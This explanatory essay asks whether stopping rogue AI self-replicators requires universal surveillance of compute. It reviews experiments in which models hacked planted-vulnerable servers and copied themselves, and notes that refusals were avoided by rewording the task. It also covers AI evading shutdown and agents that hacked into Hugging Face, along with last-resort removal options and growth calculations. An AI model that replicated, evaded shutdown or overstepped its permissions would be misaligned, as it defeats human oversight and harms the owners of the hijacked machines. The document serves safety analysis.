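# Does stopping rogue AI replicators require universal surveillance and control of compute?

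## The argument and its terms

A rogue replicator is an AI system that copies itself to new machines and keeps running without the permission of its developer or any lawful operator. Such a system could spread faster than human investigators work, so several authors have proposed using other AI systems to stop dangerous AI. But if a single missed copy can grow into a population that nobody can remove, the defenders have to catch every copy almost at once, wherever it starts. That seems to require monitoring every computer a replicator could run on, every network it could cross and every payment that could rent it a machine. On this reasoning, a narrow defensive task leads to control over most human activity, even if everyone involved wanted only the narrow task.

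This is a large conclusion to draw from a modest premise. The argument for it rests partly on logic, partly on measurable facts such as how fast copies multiply and what hardware they need, and partly on how people write the defenders' instructions.

### Four terms

The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights (its learned parameters), the application code around them and the software environment they run in. A replicator is rogue if it does this without permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a population of agents that outlives the task it was deployed for and can secure computing power and evade shutdown.

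One experiment comes close to an example of a rogue replicator. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave a single prompt to an open-weight model (one whose learned parameters anyone can download and run). The model broke into a deliberately vulnerable server, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same to the next server without human help. This was not a rogue replicator, because the researchers had set up the targets and ended the run. It would have become one if the copies had kept spreading through other people's servers after the researchers could no longer stop them.

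The definition covers replicators that criminals release on purpose as well as those that escape on their own, but not every AI system that oversteps its permissions. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* describes AI agents that broke out of their test environment and hacked into the company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Such a break-in counts as rogue replication only if it leaves running copies of the AI behind. The definition also covers agents that could spread without copying their weights, which are very large files. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses such agents. A rogue replicator need not be very dangerous. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) acknowledges that some systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. The case for drastic prevention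 is strongest for replicators that could cause such harm.

An AI enforcer is an AI system assigned to find and stop rogue replicators. A simple one might run at a cloud company and look for the traces that Air and colleagues list, such as large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips and network scanning. It would disconnect any machine where several of these traces appear together.

Compute means the chips and machines that people use to train and run AI. A data centre with 100,000 processors is compute, and so is a gaming computer with a good graphics card. A replicator needs only enough compute to run, which is far less than training takes. Barnett points out that a model at the frontier of capability may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train, but runs on a cluster of only a few.

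Preventive surveillance is watching people or machines before any offence has happened, to prevent one. Airport staff practise it when they X-ray every passenger's bag, but a detective who follows a burglary suspect does not. A cloud company would be practising it if it inspected all its customers' work for signs of a replicator without reason to suspect any of them.

### Why some authors want AI to police AI

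The usual reason is speed. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, complained that government regulators were slow, unsophisticated and failing to keep up with technology. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, a blog post about the power of leading AI companies, makes the point with the analogy that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. As a rough comparison, a new copy in the replication experiment took up to about an hour, while companies typically need days to notice an intruder.

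The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if people knew how to make superintelligent AI safe, it would still be unclear how to stop someone from also building a rogue one.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) adds an argument from competition. Suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival instructs its own agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has every option the law-abiding agent has, plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to do better, and people will tend to copy what does better. Similarly, a replicator that steals machines or money has more ways to multiply than one that asks permission. This is only a tendency, and it assumes that rule-breaking mostly goes unpunished. A force that reliably removed rule-breakers would reverse the advantage, and Hendrycks proposes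 an "AI Leviathan" as such a force.

The name Leviathan comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. Hendrycks also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that humans stopped would-be tyrants by banding together, helped by weapons that let a weak person defeat a strong one. In the AI version, many AI systems with differing goals join with humans who consent to the collective representing them. They give up some of their power in exchange for protection and order, and together they restrain any single AI that tries to seize too much power, whether for itself or for a malicious owner. Hendrycks thinks that regulation and incentives could help prevent such an AI from appearing, but that the Leviathan is the best protection against one that already exists. He wants the technical groundwork laid early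 and cites the internet as a warning, because its designers did not have security in mind and it has needed patches ever since.

Hendrycks does not consider the scheme foolproof. It works only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, and he notes that power and resources often become concentrated among the most powerful. It is also unclear what would serve as weapons if AI systems turn out to be hard to destroy. Worse, the members could collude against humans, which he calls catastrophic. To guard against this, he wants the collective to remain dependent on humans, but he concedes that humans have little to offer advanced AI and that evolutionary pressure would work against any dependence designers built in. The Leviathan also replaces the risk from a single agent with the systemic risk that the collective as a whole goes wrong. Hendrycks considers it only plausible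 that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less risky than one powerful AI.

Planned Obsolescence applies the worry about a dominant member to competition between companies. If one company got far enough ahead of its rivals, everyone else might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model).

### The argument in six steps

Hendrycks's account of the Leviathan doesn't specify how much it would have to monitor to be effective. The surveillance argument is an answer to that question.

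1. Nobody can deter rogue replicators with the threat of punishment, and nobody can remove them cheaply once they are widespread.
2. They multiply fast, so enforcers must find them early, inside the detection window: the time between a replicator's first copy and the point at which removing it is no longer practical.
3. Nobody knows in advance where one will start, so the watching must be broad. Coverage, the share of usable machines that the enforcers can observe and act on, has to come close to the whole.
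4. Broad watching means watching the things a replicator needs, which are compute to run on, networks to move across and payments to rent machines.
5. Watching achieves nothing unless the enforcers also have the power to act on what they see and to forbid what they cannot see.
6. The enforcers' mandate therefore widens, from stopping one rare kind of software to controlling most of what people do with computers.

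This argument is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom makes all of it. Most were arguing for something else, and some were concerned with dangers other than self-copying software. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are mainly empirical, and step 3 is mainly logical. Step 5 depends partly on logic and partly on how people design the enforcer, and step 6 depends mostly on that design.

The main source for the claim in step 1 that removal is difficult is Barnett, who classes the release of autonomous AI models as "almost impossible" to reverse. Air and colleagues explain that a spreading population has no single off switch, so somebody has to disable every copy. The claim about deterrence draws on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which argues that an AI with a drive to preserve itself has reason to gamble on a small chance of success if it expects deletion anyway. Step 1 resembles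 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis that some technology could devastate civilisation by default unless states greatly extend their preventive policing. Evidence could overturn either of the two claims in step 1.

The speed in step 2 also comes from Air and colleagues. It follows logically that if a population keeps doubling and the capacity to remove copies has a ceiling, there is a deadline for stopping it. The length of that deadline is an empirical question. The researchers measured copying times on servers they had built to be easy to break into, and the model knew which server to attack. They write that in the wild, the main bottleneck would probably be finding servers that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with suitable chips. If a replicator needs weeks rather than minutes to find its next machine, there is far more time to stop it.

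Step 3 has an early source in *Environments for killing AIs* (2013), an essay about AI systems that agree to limit their own self-improvement and form a "posse" against any member that cheats. To catch a cheat or a hidden newcomer, the posse needs a "Watcher" with an effective view of a high proportion of the useful resources connected to the internet. The inference is sound if any unwatched machine can host a replicator and one undetected replicator is enough for disaster. But the essay does not require total coverage. It counts each office or campus network as one device, which reduces the number of "serious" devices to about a million, and it requires only that every member of the posse keep more resources than the rogue, which allows many machines to go unwatched.

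Most of step 4 comes from Barnett, though he writes about a government ban on training dangerous models and treats replicators as one case among several. His regime begins with large clusters of AI chips. If a dangerous model already exists and can run on a few chips, small clusters need monitoring as well. If developers learn to spread training over many small sites, internet providers might have to look for suspicious data transfers, and enforcing limits on research could mean regularly interviewing researchers about their work. The burden grows as the dangerous activity needs less hardware, so whether step 4 holds depends on how much it needs. Step 4 adds payments to his list because a replicator that does not break into machines has to rent them.

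The first half of step 5 is nearly a truism, since an alarm stops nothing if nobody can act on it. *Environments for killing AIs* calls for the rogue to be running on computers that others can quickly switch off or disconnect, or for the monitor to have some power to alter the rogue's code. The second half, the power to forbid what the enforcers cannot see, is more contentious and comes from the same essay. The essay reverses the burden of proof, so that any AI counts as rogue unless it provably keeps itself open to monitoring, and suggests limiting the supply of computers that others cannot control. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a related idea, in which an early and still fairly weak general AI would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then keep up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. But the ban on unseen places follows only if the enforcer must prevent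 every outbreak, because an enforcer that can tolerate a few small ones can leave some places alone.

Step 6 concerns mandate widening, the growth of an enforcer's powers beyond its first task. Goertzel describes the end point of this process better than the path to it. His "AI Nanny" is a somewhat superhuman AI that would protect humanity from its own technology for up to 200 years. It would have links to worldwide surveillance, control of a massive force of robots, and a mandate to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals. Goertzel gave it this broad mandate from the start, along with a strong inhibition against anything that a large majority of humans would oppose, so his essay is no evidence that a narrow task grows into a broad one. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* comes closer, since it begins with a superintelligence that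 keeps the peace and ends up having it block rival superintelligences. Whether an enforcer's mandate widens depends heavily on its instructions. If it must ensure that no rogue replicator ever runs anywhere, more power is always useful because it further lowers the chance of missing one, whereas an enforcer that only has to keep the number of copies falling will eventually have enough power.

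## Why punishment and late removal are thought to fail

Societies deal with most crime after it happens. The police catch some burglars, the risk of prison deters other people, and everyone tolerates the burglaries that remain. This approach would not work for rogue replicators if threats did not deter them and nobody could remove them once they had spread. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom's 2019 paper on dangerous technology in general, gives the fullest account of how the approach could fail, though it mentions AI only in passing.

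### Easy nukes and the undeterrable few

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard could try to keep this secret, but he would have to explain the danger to his colleagues to persuade them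 to keep quiet, and other scientists would discover it anyway. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Meanwhile extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, the authorities eventually use paid informants, raid homes frequently and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials.

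The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

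- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

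Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. If each of them could destroy a city, civilisation would not survive, even if the threat of prison deterred everyone else. He therefore thinks deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police were certain to catch every offender.

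Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with some future invention would take one destructive person, a thousand or a million. He treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the reduction makes a difference in only 5 to 10 per cent of the range.

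Restricting materials works when the ingredients are rare, as they are for real nuclear weapons, but fails when they are already everywhere by the time someone discovers the danger. Replicators need compute, so restricting it is more likely to work if the hardware they need is rare, like plutonium, than if it is common, like glass. Bostrom also considers giving up technological development altogether, but he thinks this is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing especially dangerous research while speeding up protective research, but this would not be enough if protection against some technology stayed much harder to develop than the technology itself.

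He concludes that a general defence requires states that can intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough that no state can opt out. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, he considers it unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, which continuously uploads video and sound from its cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The names are deliberately Orwellian. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and faces until an investigation needs them. Software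 and people watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom does not estimate the system's cost, but he says that if it fell to about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year, which is under 1 per cent if world output exceeds $112 trillion. He thinks the system would plausibly save money at that price, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. The calculation does not include the loss of privacy or the risk of abuse.

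The system would take many years to build, but a new danger might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this could make oppression more likely and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism". As one safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate.

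He does not say whether the world should build any of this. His argument gives one reason in favour, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, which he regards as an open question. He lists some drawbacks but says almost nothing more about them, and he leaves others to weigh them against the benefits. He would start with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories. The argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, which would include releasing a dangerous replicator but probably not running an unregistered AI model at home.

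This last restriction is weaker than it looks because it limits only what the authorities may stop. The freedom tags still have to record everyone to catch the few people preparing a massacre, so a state that wanted to suppress something less widely condemned would already have the recordings.

The Panopticon is also a poor fit for AI in one respect, because it watches people, and stopping a replicator that is already running requires watching machines. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, since the cameras would show them what people type and what is on their screens. That might catch someone about to release a replicator, but it would not catch one already copying itself between servers with nobody at the keyboard.

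### Threatening a replicator

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, extend the case against deterrence from people to software in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They write that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may have little effect on it.

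This argument takes up a single paragraph, has no experiment to support it, and is hedged with "might" and "may". It also fails to separate two reasons why a threat could fail. The AI may be unable to understand and weigh the threat, or the authorities may have little to threaten it with. A highly capable AI could presumably understand and weigh a threat, so the second reason is the more relevant one. A replicator has no salary to lose and cannot go to prison, and the threat of deleting one copy may not deter it if it cares about its goals and other copies can keep pursuing them. Deleting every copy would be a real punishment, but the threat is credible only if somebody can do it. So deterrence fails partly because removal fails, and a reliable way to remove replicators would also make threats against them more credible.

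Even if threats of punishment do not deter the replicator, they can still influence people. A developer who expects to be held liable for an escape has a reason to secure its models, and a cloud company that expects a fine has a reason to check what its customers run. These threats would not stop the apocalyptic residual or prevent accidents that happen despite sensible precautions, but they should reduce the number of outbreaks.

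Generous and colleagues ask for fairly modest measures compared with the Panopticon. They want disciplined monitoring, including a computer, cut off from all networks, where researchers could study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They want stronger operational security, because developers currently train AI systems on public descriptions of the methods for catching them, which Generous and colleagues compare to giving an adversary one's war plans. They also want dedicated teams and resources in place before a malicious AI escapes.

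### Removing a replicator that has spread

The best evidence on late removal comes from *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer examined three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. He chose options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

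**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead detonated in space sends out a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. A single detonation also produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take around 150 detonations, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover.

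The collateral damage could be enormous. Long cables pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse might wreck the electricity grid while leaving many computers intact. The AI would lose power, but people would also lose the electricity, computers and communications they needed to fight back. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

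Shutting down the internet could stop a replicator from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. One way is to disrupt the routing system, through which networks tell each other where to send data. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

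Another way is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers are headquartered in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more tractable option. Most lookups would still work for about a day, because other servers keep copies of the records. The larger problem is that a replicator could use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist for human convenience.

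Physically disconnecting the internet is harder still. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain. Any of these shutdowns would harm banking, public safety, industry and the armed forces. None would delete any copies of the replicator, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

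**Counter-AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that defenders could release. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They would behave much like rogue replicators, except that a government had released them. Ideally they would have a kill switch, though the rogue AI might find it and use it to shut them down. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to be strong enough to beat an unrestricted adversary while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. Its main advantage is that it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. He considers counter-AI more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative.

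Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so prevention is imperative. This supports the claim that late removal is difficult, but only for a severe case. He assumes a very capable AI, and several of the options fail only because it finds a clever way round them. A cruder replicator might lack such workarounds and depend on website names just as people do. He also leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse wherever defenders can identify specific targets. He does not assess attempts to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI either, but calls them likely critical parts of an overall strategy.

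He does not argue for universal surveillance either. He lists several preventive measures without ranking them, including halting AI development, research on making AI safe, and using other AI systems as guardrails. He also stresses planning with other countries before a crisis, which would allow many coordinated local responses instead of a single drastic global one.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports similar conclusions from four RAND sessions in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible. This is informed opinion about agents that had already spread very widely, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to stop them earlier. More usefully, the sessions found that participants wanted incompatible responses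 depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so a government could lose valuable time working out what it was facing. Participants asked for faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance.

### Is surveillance necessary, and would it be enough?

Surveillance is not necessarily the answer, even if punishment and late removal both fail. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes Bostrom's worry seriously but points out that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building regulations. Likewise, a replicator that could overrun badly secured servers might fail to spread on well-secured ones.

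Conversely, harmless-looking surroundings can hide a danger. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood the chemistry, they might be able to set the planet's surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example illustrates how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it.

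Nielsen is reluctant to accept the Panopticon and suspects that there are other ways out, though he does not say what they are. He asks whether people could design surveillance that reliably prevents catastrophe while protecting liberty at least as well as today's societies do. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", where "provably" means with very strong guarantees. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet seems to have done people relatively little harm. So far this is a research question without a design. If somebody answered it, the surveillance argument's step from surveillance to control would be less direct.

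Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes the economic and political case against Bostrom. In the discussion below it, Tabarrok argues that worldwide surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with a technology that lets individuals cause mass destruction. He says protective technology could be enough, as vaccines and protective equipment could be against an engineered virus. And even if a state can see a danger coming, it may have no interest in stopping it. Governments already subsidise farming and fossil fuels in harmful ways, he notes, because small, well-organised groups benefit.

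Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. Such a state could protect the world only by staying in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might create rival centres of power, and develop dangerous weapons and AI for its own use. He thinks states caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold of devastation, such as the Mongol conquests and the mass killings under the Khmer Rouge.

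One reader of the essay replied that Bostrom analyses the Panopticon without recommending it. This is largely right, although Tabarrok could point to Bostrom's statement in the paper's summary that a general defence against such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Another reader objected that a remedy must be deployed as well as discovered, and that a defence may have to work everywhere all the time, while an attacker may need to succeed only once in one place. The same reader suggested that surveillance might be needed only during an unusually dangerous period. Tabarrok answered that nobody has shown how to take such powers back afterwards.

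The most important reply for replicators relies on the definition of a black ball as a technology that devastates civilisation by default. If vaccines or protective equipment would be enough to save civilisation from a technology, that technology is not a black ball. This answers the objection to Bostrom's reasoning, but his conclusion then applies to replicators only if ordinary protection against them would fail, which needs a separate argument.

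### Whether replicators belong in Bostrom's category

Bostrom classes "easy nukes" as a Type-1 vulnerability, in which it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. A single running copy of an AI model does not obviously cause harm on either scale, and may only use someone's electricity. A nuclear explosion destroys a city at once, but a replicator becomes a catastrophe only if it multiplies, escapes removal and can do serious damage once there are many copies.

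If all of that happens, a replicator resembles another of Bostrom's Type-1 examples, a pathogen that could kill billions after one release. Preventing every release would then be very important. But if defenders can usually contain an outbreak, each release is a limited incident, like an ordinary computer virus. Civilisation would be in danger only if a great many outbreaks happened at once or one got past the defenders.

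Bostrom's argument depends on the apocalyptic residual, the people who would choose to cause mass destruction, because a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it. A replicator can escape without anyone wanting it to, so the danger would remain even if nobody were malicious. A malicious person may also release a replicator that is too weak to spread. Counting malicious people, as Bostrom does, therefore gives little idea of how many dangerous outbreaks to expect.

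Bostrom's "runaway mob" scenario is closer to rogue AI replication in its mechanics. A mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, and it becomes more formidable as it grows. He places it in a different category, Type-2b, where many actors each do a little damage that adds up to devastation. He thinks some versions of it might call for unprecedented surveillance and social control. But he puts a much worse version of global warming in the same category, and he sees no need to stop every polluter beforehand. Emissions take time to build up, the authorities can hold polluters accountable afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape notice.

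Replicators resemble the mob if a small population quickly becomes too strong to remove, and they resemble polluters if defenders have time to find most copies and can tolerate missing some. Bostrom judges whether surveillance could stop a danger by asking how long the destructive act takes, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can tell them apart from harmless activity. For replicators, the time available depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast defenders can remove them.

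## How much time a growing replicator leaves

If the number of running copies doubles at a steady rate, a short formula gives the length of the detection window. Let N0 be the number of copies at the start, Nc the critical size beyond which removal is no longer practical, and d the doubling time. After a time t there are N0 × 2^(t/d) copies. Setting this equal to Nc and solving for the time gives

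T = d × log2(Nc/N0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings, and d is how long each one takes. Growing from one copy to 1,000 takes almost exactly ten doublings, so the window is about ten times the doubling time. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody has established how many copies would make removal impractical. The window doesn't depend much on this critical size. Raising it a thousandfold, to a million copies, only doubles the window, whereas the window grows in direct proportion to the doubling time.

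### Nine hours or 300 days

The most alarming estimate comes from Palisade Research, the organisation behind the replication experiment by Air and colleagues. Its public simulator extrapolates the experiment to a world with unlimited targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That is 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. At that rate, the 1,000th copy would appear just under nine hours after the first.

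A replicator that doesn't break into computers has to earn money, honestly or by fraud, and rent them. If it needs a month to earn enough to double its numbers, it takes about 300 days to grow from one copy to 1,000. The month is an assumption, since nobody has measured how fast such a replicator would grow.

An Anthropic study of small AI models that spread across cheap household devices suggests something in between. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If "a few" means three, the window is 30 days.

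| Doubling time | From 1 to 1,000 | From 1 to 1,000,000 | Number after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 minutes (Palisade's simulator) | 9 hours | 17 hours | more than all the machines on Earth |
| 3 days (household devices) | 30 days | 60 days | 10 |
| 30 days (rented machines) | 300 days | 600 days | 1 |

The last column uses ten days because that is the median time a company takes to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. If defenders took that long, they would find the slowest replicator before it had doubled once, but they would find the fastest long after it had run out of machines to infect.

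Fast growth is even harder to handle because it also lowers the critical size. A population of N copies that doubles every d days adds about 0.69 × N/d copies a day. Suppose defenders can find and remove 100 copies a day. A population that doubles every 53 minutes outgrows them once it has about five copies, a little over two hours after the start. One that doubles every month outgrows them at about 4,300 copies, after roughly a year.

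The case for monitoring in advance therefore depends heavily on which doubling time is realistic. If an outbreak that starts at six in the evening can pass 1,000 copies before three in the morning, nobody has time to open an investigation, get a court order and call the cloud companies. The monitors have to be already running and authorized to disconnect machines. If reaching 1,000 copies takes 300 days, defenders can wait for the first complaint, trace the payments, ask the companies renting out the machines to close the accounts, and learn from their mistakes between doublings. Monitoring in advance would still help them, but they could manage without it.

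### Where the nine-hour figure comes from

Air and colleagues ran over 1,000 trials. The agents were several versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, along with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. In the main test, an agent succeeded if the model it installed on a second machine answered requests. The rates below exclude trials in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent | Model it copied | Successes |
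|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
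| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Some models often refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 times, so it succeeded in only 7% of all its trials. Refusals are weak protection because they were inconsistent, the researchers could avoid them by describing the task differently, and anyone with a model's weights can train them away.

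The copies could make further copies, though less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, where the targets also differed. In the run that needed only one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The conditions strongly favoured the agent. The researchers planted a weakness in each target and left out the firewalls and intrusion detection that a real company would use. Nobody was defending the machines, and the prompt told the agent to copy the model. The trials are good evidence that current models can do the copying once they have found a weak machine with suitable chips, but poor evidence of how often that would happen outside a laboratory.

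A simple calculation reproduces the simulator's result and makes the assumptions easy to change. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Suppose that every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did. The population then grows by a factor of 1.81 each round and reaches about 13,300 copies after 16 rounds, or 12 hours. In general, if a round takes time r and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the doubling time is r × ln 2/ln(1 + p).

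Opus's 81% success rate is probably too high to use here. Only Anthropic has Opus's weights, so in the experiment Opus set up copies of Qwen, which would then replicate at Qwen's success rate. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33%, the doubling time is 109 minutes and the window is 18 hours. At the 6% that the larger Qwen model achieved on the third machine, the window is nearly four days. Still, open-weight models keep improving. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that they were four to eight months behind the best closed models. By that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Opus 4.6 was due between June and October 2026.

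Assuming an unlimited supply of targets affects the window far more than the success rate does. If each copy needs a day to find its next vulnerable machine, the window grows from nine hours to 12 days, even at an 81% success rate. If it needs a week, the window is 82 days. Air and colleagues did not test this search at scale.

### What worms did in the wild

Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without human help, provide real measurements of unchecked growth. On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers, doubling about every 37 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. By the formula, Code Red would take about six hours to reach 1,000 machines, and Slammer would take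 85 seconds.

Slammer also shows where the formula stops working. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), an early analysis posted to the NANOG mailing list for network operators, reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. At one doubling every 8.5 seconds, that should have taken less than two and a half minutes, but growth slowed after about three minutes because parts of the network had no capacity left to carry the worm's traffic. A replicator would also slow down as it used up vulnerable machines or bandwidth, but this helps defenders little if the population has already passed the critical size.

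A doubling time of 53 minutes is not absurd, since Code Red doubled faster than that a quarter of a century ago. But the worms spread so fast because they were small programs and any computer running the vulnerable software could host them. Slammer did not wait for one machine to reply before it attacked the next. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, which would take around 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, and the copy runs only on a machine with powerful graphics chips. A replicator could match Code Red's speed if it spread between well-connected servers that had such chips and poor security, but few servers on the internet have the chips.

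### Earning and renting

A replicator that pays for its compute isn't limited by the shortage of poorly secured machines, but it needs an income. METR, a research nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, drew attention to such threats in 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to Air and colleagues' summary, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

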